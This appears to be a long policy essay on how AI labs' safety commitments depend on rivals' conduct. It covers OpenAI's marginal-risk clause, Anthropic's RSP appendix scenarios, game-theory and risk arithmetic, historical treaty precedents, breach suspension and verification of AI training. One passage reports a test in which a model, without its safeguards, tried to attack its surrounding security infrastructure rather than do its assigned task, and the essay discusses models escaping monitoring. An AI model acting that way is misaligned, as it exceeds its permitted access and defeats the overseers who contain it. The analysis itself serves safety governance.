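The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer assesses whether the risks from its own model are acceptable and, if they aren't, is supposed to reduce them before proceeding. The developer can do less testing if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model already on the market, but it must have good grounds to consider the reference model safe. The marginal-risk argument, by contrast, relies on existing models being dangerous. These provisions of the Code don't seem to let a developer accept a higher risk because a competitor has.

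OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the same kind of acceptance rule, under which OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels without further mitigations. Other companies' models can still enter the analysis, because OpenAI uses market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" when it estimates risk. But if OpenAI invoked its marginal-risk clause, it would lower only its own voluntary standard, not the legal one. The clause gives the company the most freedom where its framework goes beyond the law, including some safeguards for models it never releases.

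### What relaxing does to the total risk

After C's breach, the total risk in the running example is 6.89 percent. Suppose A eases its monitoring, so that its own risk rises from 1 to 4 percent. A is still safer than C, whose risk is 5 percent. But the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe falls to 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 90.29 percent, so the total risk rises to 9.71 percent. If B does the same, the total reaches 12.45 percent, and A and B together have added more risk than C's breach did. Only the condition on overall risk forbids this, since both labs have kept their promise to be more protective than C.

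C's breach only slightly reduces the risk that A's relaxation adds. If A's risk goes from p to q, and r is the chance that at least one of the other labs causes a catastrophe, the total risk rises by (q − p) × (1 − r). A's move from 1 to 4 percent therefore adds 2.94 percentage points when C complies and 2.82 after C's breach, about 4 percent less. Even if C's risk were 50 percent, A's relaxation would add about 1.5 points.

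The marginal-risk argument depends on a different condition, that A's extra risk overlaps with C's. If all of A's extra 3 points come from criminals who would misuse its model, and 90 percent of this danger exists anyway because they can use C's model, then A's relaxation adds only about 0.3 points to its own share. The total rises from 6.89 to about 7.17 percent. This is the best case for a release clause, and it requires C's model to be as capable as A's for the criminals' purposes and as easy to obtain. If C is well behind, or sells only to a few customers, A would be giving criminals something new.

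The risk of accidents caused by one lab's models hardly overlaps with the risk from a rival's. OpenAI plans for two main routes to severe cyber harm from Astra, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack surrounding security infrastructure 56 percent of the time instead of solving its assigned task. If OpenAI weakened its monitoring because a rival monitored badly, any escape by an OpenAI model would be in addition to any from the rival, and the rival's poor monitoring would not make it less likely. A well-designed clause would therefore let a lab relax some protections against misuse but none of its protections against its own models. OpenAI's clause applies to "the level of safeguards" in a capability area and doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of protection, although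 an honest assessment of overall risk should.

The baseline a lab uses to measure the increase also matters. An increase of 0.28 points, from 6.89 to 7.17 percent, might well not count as meaningful. But if A relaxes ten times in steps of that size, and compares each step only with the one before, it ends up at 9.71 percent without making a meaningful change. OpenAI doesn't specify a baseline. The drafters could fix this by requiring labs to measure every adjustment against the risk that would exist if they had kept their original safeguards.

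### Why two labs cannot both relax against each other

If two labs have release clauses, the requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents a race to the bottom in which A relaxes because B is unsafe, B relaxes because A has relaxed, and so on. This assumes that both labs measure protection the same way. A's safeguards cannot be better than B's while B's are better than A's, so at most one lab can be relaxing in reliance on the other.

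The same logic applies to any number of labs. The clause never permits the least safe lab to lower its standards further, because no rival is less safe. If that lab is C, A and B may lower their standards towards C's level but not below it. C can only have reached that level by breaking the rule or never accepting it, so the clause lets other labs follow an existing breach but doesn't permit the first one.

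This protection disappears if each lab uses its own measure. Suppose A scores 8 out of 10 for monitoring and 4 for refusing dangerous requests, while B scores 4 and 8. A gives monitoring 70 percent of the weight, so it rates itself at 6.8 and B at 5.2. B gives refusals 70 percent of the weight, so it rates itself at 6.8 and A at 5.2. Each lab sincerely believes that it is safer and has room to cut back. If they take turns cutting back in small steps until both have halved both scores, each still rates itself ahead, by 3.4 to 2.6, and can keep cutting.

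One remedy is to require that A match or exceed B on every kind of safeguard, and exceed it on at least one. In this example neither lab meets that standard, so neither may relax its rules. Some critics of OpenAI's clause proposed a similar test, applied by a trusted third party. They also wanted the relaxing lab's model to be no more capable than the rival's. Under such a test, a lab with a good but unusual mix of safeguards might never qualify, even against a much more careless rival, but that seems acceptable for a clause that permits more danger.

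### Critics and defenders

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He was mostly criticizing companies that race to build uncontrollable AI while admitting the dangers. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, criticized the clause more directly. He thought it signalled that nothing OpenAI says about safety is fixed and that competitive pressure really drives its decisions.

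Marcus is right that the clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its competitors. But OpenAI could also have changed the unconditional promise he seems to prefer, since it can amend its framework at any time without having to show that a rival was unsafe or that its own safeguards are still better.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety policies, made a similar point in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He called the section on marginal risk good. He did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards above a rival's, but he thought a public promise to do so and to share evidence was better than no promise. He also thought that if OpenAI's safeguards were ever inadequate, the clause could make it easier for the company to admit it. A company that is never permitted to fall short has a reason to deny that it has. The clause has this benefit only if the company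 uses it to disclose inadequate safeguards rather than to excuse them, and Stein-Perlman doubted that the framework was strong enough to constrain OpenAI in any case.

Defenders of release clauses can still use Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, that a careful developer who falls behind loses influence on safety. This argument gives a reason to relax the rule even where A's extra risk does not overlap with C's, because A might reduce the risk from others.

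If A relaxes to 4 percent, it needs to bring C's risk down from 5 percent to about 2 percent just to return the total to 6.89 percent. If A relaxes only to 2 percent, it needs to bring C's risk down to about 4 percent. For each point of risk A takes on, it must remove roughly a point elsewhere. A could do this by developing monitoring that C adopts, or by helping to pass a law that binds C. But C has already declined to run a test that A and B passed, so it is unlikely to improve voluntarily.

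The argument also assumes that keeping the safeguards would make A fall far behind. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that short delays don't have this effect. It paused some training for two weeks, held back larger runs for longer and delayed parts of Astra's development, yet Astra was still the most capable model it had broadly deployed. A developer that stopped for a year while others carried on might fall far behind. The defence is therefore strongest for long, burdensome safeguards that a rival will never adopt, and weak for the short delays OpenAI has accepted. It is also open to abuse, because any company that wants to win can describe winning as a contribution to safety. OpenAI's clause as it stands leaves little room for this defence, since a promise of future influence doesn't remove a meaningful increase in risk today.

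### The naval escalator clause

The naval treaties between the world wars capped the size and number of warships, and their drafters worried about countries that might build more. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 included a similar exception, which let a party exceed its limits if building by an outside country endangered its security. The other parties could then increase their own fleets in proportion, so people called this an escalator clause.

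Britain, the United States and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936, after Japan had left the negotiations. They kept the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship. If a country outside the treaty built bigger ones, a party could depart from the limit, but only as far as it considered necessary for its security. It had to notify the other parties, give its reasons and consult them, so that they could keep the departures as small as possible.

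By early 1938 the three governments suspected that Japan was building much larger battleships. In February they asked Japan for an assurance that it wasn't and warned that they would otherwise assume that it was. Japan would not disclose its plans, so the three governments invoked the escalator clause at the end of March and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons. The Americans used the whole allowance for their Iowa class. Britain announced that it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, and France said it would keep to 35,000 as long as no other power in continental Europe went higher.

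The suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. The three governments had nothing like the rigorous confirmation that OpenAI requires, and if they had needed it, secrecy would have protected Japan from any response. Instead, they treated Japan's refusal to answer a direct question as evidence. Drafters of an AI agreement could also count a refusal as evidence, but AI companies keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons, and a lab that wants to relax its safety rule could ask a question that no rival would answer. A refusal is stronger evidence if all the parties already exchange the information in question, as the naval powers did under their treaty.

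The naval clause also preserved some restraint for a while. The parties raised their common ceiling instead of abandoning limits, and two of the three did not use all of the new allowance. War broke out in September 1939, so nobody can know how long the higher ceiling would have lasted.

A larger battleship helped defend the country that built it against Japan's larger battleships, but weakening A's monitoring gives A no protection against C's model and adds a new danger. The naval precedent therefore supports letting a careful lab spend more on defence when a rival is unsafe, or build a defensive system that the rule would otherwise forbid. It offers much less support for letting that lab drop its safeguards to save time or money.

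## Commitments that apply only if others comply

Under a release clause, a lab starts at a high standard and may lower it if others fail to comply, while under a matching commitment it starts at a lower standard and must raise it if others comply. How much the starting point matters depends on how sure the lab must be about its rivals' compliance before it changes its standard.

Suppose A has to be 90 percent sure whether C runs the monitoring test before A's own duty changes. Under a release clause, A must run the test until it is 90 percent sure that C doesn't. Under a matching commitment, A doesn't have to run the test until it is 90 percent sure that C does. If A puts the chance that C tests between 10 and 90 percent, it must test under the release clause but not under the matching commitment. If A had to be only 60 percent sure, the two clauses would differ only between 40 and 60 percent.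 A stricter standard of proof therefore makes a release clause safer and a matching commitment weaker.

Suppose all three labs are willing to run the test if the others do, but none can check whether the others are running it. With release clauses, all three keep testing and the total risk stays at 2.97 percent. With matching commitments, no lab has to start. If none does and each adds a 5 percent risk, the total is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.26 percent, even though every lab would have preferred the safer result.

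The two clauses also give labs different incentives to investigate each other. Under a release clause, a lab that wants less work will look for breaches, because it must find one to use the clause. Under a matching commitment, the same lab does better not to look, because its duty stays low as long as it doesn't know whether its rivals comply. But a lab that wants its rivals to be safer can use a matching commitment to bind them by proving that its own safeguards are good.

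The best argument for matching commitments is that a company may accept a duty that applies only if others comply, but refuse one it might have to bear alone. If so, the realistic alternative to a strong matching commitment may be a weak unconditional one.

### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

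The gap between the two lists is small at the lowest threshold, which covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, such as classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests). It also expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will meet its recommendation for the industry.

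For models that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons of this kind, Anthropic plans to extend the same protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past a model's safeguards or misuse stolen weights. Meeting that standard would probably take security at about the level that the research organisation RAND calls SL4, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. They point out that SL4 was a commitment in the old policy and is now only a recommendation.

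The gap between Anthropic's own plans and the recommendation is widest at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment and have an outside expert review its published risk reports. The recommendation is about results. A developer should have a strong argument that its models will not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, and the chance that a model causes a catastrophe by itself.

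Anthropic could finish everything on its own list and still not have this argument. It has already finished one item, an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards, about three months before its target date (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)). That work was useful, and Anthropic could do it without any rival doing the same. But a company can promise to build a testing system much more confidently than it can promise good results.

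### The three scenarios

Appendix A of the policy sets out when Anthropic will do more because of what competitors do. Two of its three scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. A model crosses that threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean two years of ordinary progress in one, so developers who normally improve their effective computing power 9-fold in a year would have to improve it about 81-fold.

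In July, Anthropic specified that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The threshold is meant to identify the start of a runaway process. A lab could therefore rely heavily on AI for its research, and have models with other dangerous capabilities, without either scenario applying.

If Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or "no longer believe[s]" that it has a significant lead. Ending the commitment on the basis of this change in belief does not require the clear evidence needed to trigger it.

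The size of the lead also limits the delay. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead, doesn't consider a three-month lead significant, and needs eight months to complete its safety argument. If its rivals keep their pace, the commitment ends after six months, two months before the argument is ready.

**Competitors with strong safety measures.** This commitment applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make strong arguments that risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can judge that level, and delay until it does. The commitment has no exception for falling behind competitors, but a single new competitor that can't make such arguments could end it.

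This trigger becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows, because it requires strong evidence of safety from all of them. If each competitor has an independent 80 percent chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence of its own safety, the chance that they all do is 64 percent with two competitors and about 33 percent with five. A competitor with excellent safeguards would still prevent the trigger from being met if it kept them secret.

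**A competitor with a better safeguard.** If one competitor has a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt something similar at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will "not necessarily delay" anything to do so. This scenario covers models at every level of capability and needs only one good competitor, so it is likely to apply much more often than the other two. It also requires much less, because Anthropic can pass over expensive safeguards, which are the ones a lab has most reason to worry about adopting alone.

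### Where Anthropic has no duty to delay

The two scenarios that can require a delay leave one combination uncovered:

| | All relevant rivals demonstrably safe | Some relevant rival unsafe or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly in the lead | Delay until the safety argument is ready or the lead shrinks | The same |
| Anthropic not clearly in the lead | Delay until its safeguards match the rivals' | No commitment to delay |

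A single unsafe rival removes Anthropic's duty to delay unless Anthropic is clearly ahead, in which case no rival is close enough to affect that duty. Anthropic also falls in the bottom right of the table if it lacks evidence. It acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

The first version of the appendix, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), did not mention pausing in this situation. Version 3.1, from April, added that the commitments don't rule out caution in other circumstances, and that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of them applies. Anthropic (2026) explained in its update log that it had always been free to pause and was only making this clearer. The added sentences, which are still in version 3.4, give Anthropic no new duty, but they prevent anyone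 from reading the appendix as a complete list of reasons to pause.

Anthropic accepts some procedural duties in this situation. If it thinks that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds only a small share of that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, not just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

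OpenAI's marginal-risk clause covers much the same situation but limits how far the company may relax its safeguards. Anthropic sets no such limits here. It has stronger rules about who must approve the decision and what it must publish, so outsiders should at least find out if it decides to go ahead despite a high risk. However, nobody outside the company decides which scenario applies. Anthropic hires a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but this review doesn't cover whether the company's substantive decisions were right.

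### Was the earlier promise unconditional?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. When version 3.0 replaced it, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The same collective-action argument appears in the policy's introduction.

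Anthropic had a second reason, according to Williams and Freund. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause, so the company had a motive not to declare it. A matching commitment weakens this motive, because crossing the threshold no longer leads automatically to a pause. Some of the motive remains, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable and may have to delay if it decides that one is.

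Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

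Readers disputed this account in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He said they had mentioned possible revisions as the company learned more, but never that the commitments depended on every other company adopting similar ones. Another thought people had expected changes to the details of the safeguards, not the removal of the promise to pause, and had made career decisions based on that promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He also pointed to his earlier writing on such commitments, which suggested escape clauses for when a developer not bound by them was close to building a more capable model.

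Two participants also disagreed about what a commitment is. One insisted that the old text had stated very clearly when Anthropic would pause, even if the company might later change the text. The other replied that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

The record partly supports both sides. The 2024 version contained a release clause in a footnote, and Williams and Freund conclude from it that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. But the opening sentence of version 2.2 contains no such condition, and in its introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic describes the previous policy as a commitment to acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description makes it hard to defend the change by saying that the promise was always conditional.

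The power to revise the policy is a weaker defence than the footnote. Anthropic can revise version 3.4 too, so if that power made the old promise conditional, it also makes the new promises conditional. A revisable promise can still make a company explain a change publicly, as Anthropic had to in February.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, reacted negatively at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the footnote to carry on, which would encourage it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also noted that Anthropic wasn't weakening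 any safeguard already in place.

They still expected drawbacks. Breaking a clear promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning that could have led others to act. A report that admits to an unacceptable risk while defending the release is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would copy the weaker promises without the new transparency. And they thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on what other companies did, such as keeping a minimum number of safety staff or requiring board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

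Other critics were harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any AI company's safety promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls having called Anthropic's pledge to slow down if every rival did too "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

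That objection applies well to the scenario in which all competitors must be safe, but not to the one in which Anthropic leads, where no rival has to do anything, or the one that requires only a single better safeguard. The critics have a stronger argument about uncertainty. Under the old policy, Anthropic could use the footnote only if it judged that a rival was unsafe, so its promise to pause still held when it lacked evidence about rivals. The new policy imposes no duty to delay when that evidence is missing.

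### Two labs that each wait for the other

Suppose two labs can each hold back or race, and score the results as follows, with A's score first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Without any promises, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B doesn't race, A scores 5 by racing instead of 4, and if B races, A scores 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and score 2 each, though both would prefer 4.

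Now each lab makes a binding promise to hold back if the other does. This rules out the two results in which one lab races while the other holds back. The labs keep their promises if both hold back, and also if both race, because then neither has met the other's condition. Both of these results are stable. If both labs are holding back and one starts to race, the other is released from its promise, and the first lab's score soon falls from 4 to 2. If both are racing and one stops, it scores 0 until the other responds. The promises therefore make it possible for both labs to hold back, but don't lead them to do so.

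Two labs that adopted the terms of Anthropic's appendix could reach a deadlock in which neither had a duty to delay. This would happen if neither was clearly ahead and neither could show that its models were safe, because each would then assess the other as a rival whose models were not proven safe.

Some computer programs can cooperate even when each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each is written to cooperate if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both programs do cooperate.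 Two companies cannot do this, because neither can read the other's decision procedure, and either can change its mind after the other has checked.

Companies can drop one of the two conditions. If B promises unconditionally to hold back, and does so, A's conditional promise obliges A to hold back too. A lab with a release clause can take B's role, because it starts at the high standard and stays there until it finds a breach. Pairing a release clause with a matching commitment therefore works better than pairing two matching commitments.

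The lab that moves first takes a risk. Suppose B loses 3 points by holding back alone while it waits for an answer, and gains 10 if A joins. Moving first is worthwhile if the chance that A joins is above 30 percent. If B needs two other labs to join, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of doing so, the chance that both join is 25 percent, so B should wait. B can reduce the risk by starting with a short pause and extending it only if the others follow.

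In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states didn't either. The United States kept this promise from the start, without waiting for the Soviet Union. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. Talks were already planned, so the announcement was only part of the reason for the treaty. It also helped that other countries could detect a test in the atmosphere.

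AI companies' first moves are harder to see. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei presents such steps as a demonstration of principles he wants in law. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run the company says it postponed. A rival that wanted to match the postponement couldn't tell how long it was. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded outside evaluators, who could confirm such dates.

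### Assurance contracts

The labs could also arrange for nobody to move first. In an assurance contract, each party agrees to do its part only if enough others sign. Crowdfunding often works like this, with backers paying only if a project reaches its target. Labs A, B and C could sign an agreement that takes effect on a set date, provided all three have signed by then. Each lab could then sign without fear of being the only one to hold back.

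Signing is then never worse than refusing for a lab that prefers joint restraint to a race. But if A expects C to refuse, A's signature makes no difference, and A may not bother to negotiate or to explain the decision to its investors. Everyone could refuse because everyone expects the others to. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to those who sign if too few others do. A lab that signs such a contract gets either joint restraint or the bonus, and both are better for it than the result of refusing. A government or foundation would have to offer the bonus, and one big enough to interest a frontier lab could be expensive.

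This works neatly only if every lab has to sign. If two signatures are enough, C may hope that A and B will sign and that it can go on racing while they hold back. But if all three must sign, any one of them can block the agreement. Suppose each lab has an independent 80 percent chance of signing, and adds a 1 percent risk if the agreement binds it and 5 percent otherwise:

- If all three must sign, the agreement takes effect 51.2 percent of the time, and the average total risk is about 8.5 percent.
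- If two are enough, it takes effect 89.6 percent of the time, and the average total risk is about 5.7 percent.

The lower threshold is better here, but it may also tempt labs to stay out. If it reduces each lab's chance of signing to 60 percent, the average risk rises to about 8.6 percent, slightly higher than if every lab were required to sign. The drafters have to guess whether labs are more likely to block an agreement or to free ride on one.

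An assurance contract also doesn't guarantee that those who sign it will do what they promised. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed up. It reached that number in 2016, but well under half of them had moved by 2022. Labs that had signed would still need a way to check that the others were running the monitoring test.

### Treaties with participation thresholds

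Many treaties work as assurance contracts between states, because they enter into force only after a set number have ratified them. The drafters decide which states count, and this choice can matter more than the number.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed ratification by any 50 states. It entered into force in January 2021 without any nuclear-armed state, so it binds only countries that had no nuclear weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, by contrast, requires ratification by 44 named states, including every country then thought to have nuclear weapons or the means to develop them. Almost three decades later, it had still not entered into force because several of the 44 had not ratified it, even though more than 170 states had.

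The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including developed countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. No country could block it alone. But after the United States, with about 36 percent of those emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia used this position to bargain, and ratified in late 2004 after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A threshold can therefore give great power to the last party needed, even if that party has no formal veto.

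An agreement between AI developers that took effect after any six signatures could do so without the most advanced lab, repeating the mistake of the nuclear prohibition treaty. One that required every frontier lab to sign might never take effect, like the test ban. A threshold based on share of the computing power used to train frontier models would be closer to Kyoto's, but it would need figures that the labs currently keep private, and a new competitor could make them out of date within months.

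Participation thresholds also differ from matching commitments once the agreement has started. A matching commitment lasts only as long as the others comply. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because it later has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty says otherwise. If a treaty between A, B and C needed three signatures to start and C then withdrew, A and B would still be bound by all their promises to each other under this rule. Drafters who want the agreement to end at that point have to add a second threshold, a number of parties below which it ends.

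## Suspending an agreement in answer to a breach

Suspension clauses are meant for a party that stays in an agreement and enjoys its benefits while breaking its rules. Such a party is harder to deal with than one that leaves, because when a party leaves, the others at least know their position.

Article 60 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the default for treaties that have no such clause. The Convention covers agreements between states, so it would not govern a contract between AI companies, but drafters could copy its rules or learn from their weaknesses.

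### What Article 60 allows

Article 60 applies only to a material breach. A state commits one if it repudiates the treaty without a legal basis, or if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Whether a violation is material depends on how important the provision is, not on how badly the state violated it. If the monitoring test is the main point of the agreement between labs A, B and C, skipping it once could be a material breach, while filing every report a week late probably would not be.

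In a treaty between two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, or to end it. In a treaty with more parties, the options depend on who is responding:

- All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and the party in breach or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty by itself, but only between itself and the party in breach.
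- Any other party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because a state that secretly rearms threatens everyone who has disarmed.

Suppose the labs have promised to share safety findings, and C leaks A's findings. A is specially affected, so it could stop sharing with C, but it would still have to share with B. If C instead trains past the threshold without passing the test, A and B can respond jointly, or each can argue that the breach has radically changed its position. But A's duty to run its own monitoring test also protects B and the public, so suspending it would work like a release clause and expose them to the extra risk too.

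Article 60 also bars states from responding to a breach by suspending the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals. If one army mistreats its prisoners, the other must still treat the prisoners it holds well, since they did not commit the breach. The public is similarly blameless when one AI company breaks an agreement with another. Drafters could therefore let companies suspend the benefits they give each other, but never the safeguards that protect outsiders.

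A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties, give its reasons and say what it proposes to do. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't found one after 12 months, any of them can start a conciliation procedure through the United Nations. A state loses its right to respond if it knows about the breach and carries on as though the treaty were still in operation. These steps discourage rash decisions, but a lab could finish a training run in three months. Drafters can set a shorter period, because a treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60.

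### Withholding performance under a contract

Contract law has a simpler rule for everyday cases. A customer who has agreed to pay on delivery doesn't have to pay until the goods arrive. Lawyers call this the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, the defence that the other side has not performed. The contract continues, so nobody needs to decide whether the breach is serious enough to end it.

It is less clear whether states can use this defence. In 1995 Greece agreed not to object to its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, joining international organisations under a provisional name. Greece objected to North Macedonia joining NATO in 2008, and later argued that North Macedonia had broken the agreement first. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2011 without deciding whether the defence applies to treaties. Greece had proved only one breach, an army unit's use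 of a banned symbol, which had stopped in 2004. The Court did not accept that Greece had objected in response to that breach.

An AI agreement could avoid this kind of dispute by pairing duties in advance. If A's duty to share safety findings with C depends on C sharing its own, A can stop sharing when C stops but must resume when C does. A could not use an old lapse that C had corrected to excuse an unrelated breach.

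### When the threat keeps parties honest

Suspension can also deter breaches if the parties usually detect cheating and rarely raise false alarms. A simple model shows how much each condition matters. Suppose that in each three-month period, a lab scores R if everybody complies and T if it alone cheats. Once anyone calls a breach, rightly or wrongly, all the labs suspend the agreement permanently and score P per period. A payoff in the next period counts d times as much as one now, where d is less than 1. If a lab cheats, the others call a breach with probability q. If nobody cheats, someone still calls one with probability e, the false alarm rate.

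Let V be a lab's total expected payoff while the agreement stands and everyone complies, and W its total payoff after a collapse. Since the lab then gets P forever, W = P/(1 − d). Complying gives

V = R + d[(1 − e)V + eW],

while cheating once and then complying gives

T + d[(1 − q)V + qW].

Compliance pays if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to T − R ≤ d(q − e)(V − W). The left side is what the lab gains immediately by cheating. The right side is the extra chance of a collapse that cheating causes, multiplied by what the lab would lose. The equation for V gives V − W = (R − P)/(1 − d(1 − e)), so the condition becomes

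T − R ≤ d(q − e)(R − P)/(1 − d(1 − e)).

If cheating once doesn't pay, cheating repeatedly doesn't either.

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.9, q = 0.5 and e = 0.05. The gain from cheating is 2, and the right side is 0.9 × 0.45 × 2 ÷ 0.145, or about 5.6, so compliance pays comfortably. It stops paying when q falls below about 21 percent:

| Chance of calling a real breach (q) | Largest gain from cheating that the threat deters | Does it deter a gain of 2? |
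|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 | Yes |
| 30% | 3.1 | Yes |
| 25% | 2.5 | Yes |
| 20% | 1.9 | No |
| 10% | 0.6 | No |

The parties therefore don't need to catch every breach, or even most of them. But false alarms reduce the value of complying. With e at 5 percent, an agreement between honest labs lasts 20 periods on average, or five years, before somebody ends it by mistake. Complying is then worth about 23.8 to each lab, compared with 30 if there were no false alarms.

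The threat also works only if labs care enough about the future. If d falls to 0.5, the right side drops to about 0.9 and cheating becomes the better choice. This could happen if a lab believed that whoever built the next model would gain such a large lead that later rounds hardly mattered. A larger prize also weakens the threat. If T rises to 10, the gain from cheating is 7, and a 50 percent chance of being caught is no longer enough to deter it. Suspension is therefore likely to deter a lab least when a breach would be most dangerous.

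The threat must also be credible. After C cheats, A and B would be worse off in a permanent race than if they forgave C and carried on. If C expects them to forgive it, the threat will do little to deter it. A and B can more credibly threaten to stop sharing things that C values and that they would lose little by withholding, such as their safety findings or early warnings about security flaws.

### What could count as evidence about AI training

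The values of q and e depend on how well the labs can check each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what large numbers of AI chips are doing. Three rely on hardware: security features built into the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work.

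The verification methods that rely on people are closest to being ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, but think most other approaches need years of research. They suggest that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well the human methods would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. To discourage false accusations, they suggest rewarding whistleblowers only when somebody can independently confirm the allegation.

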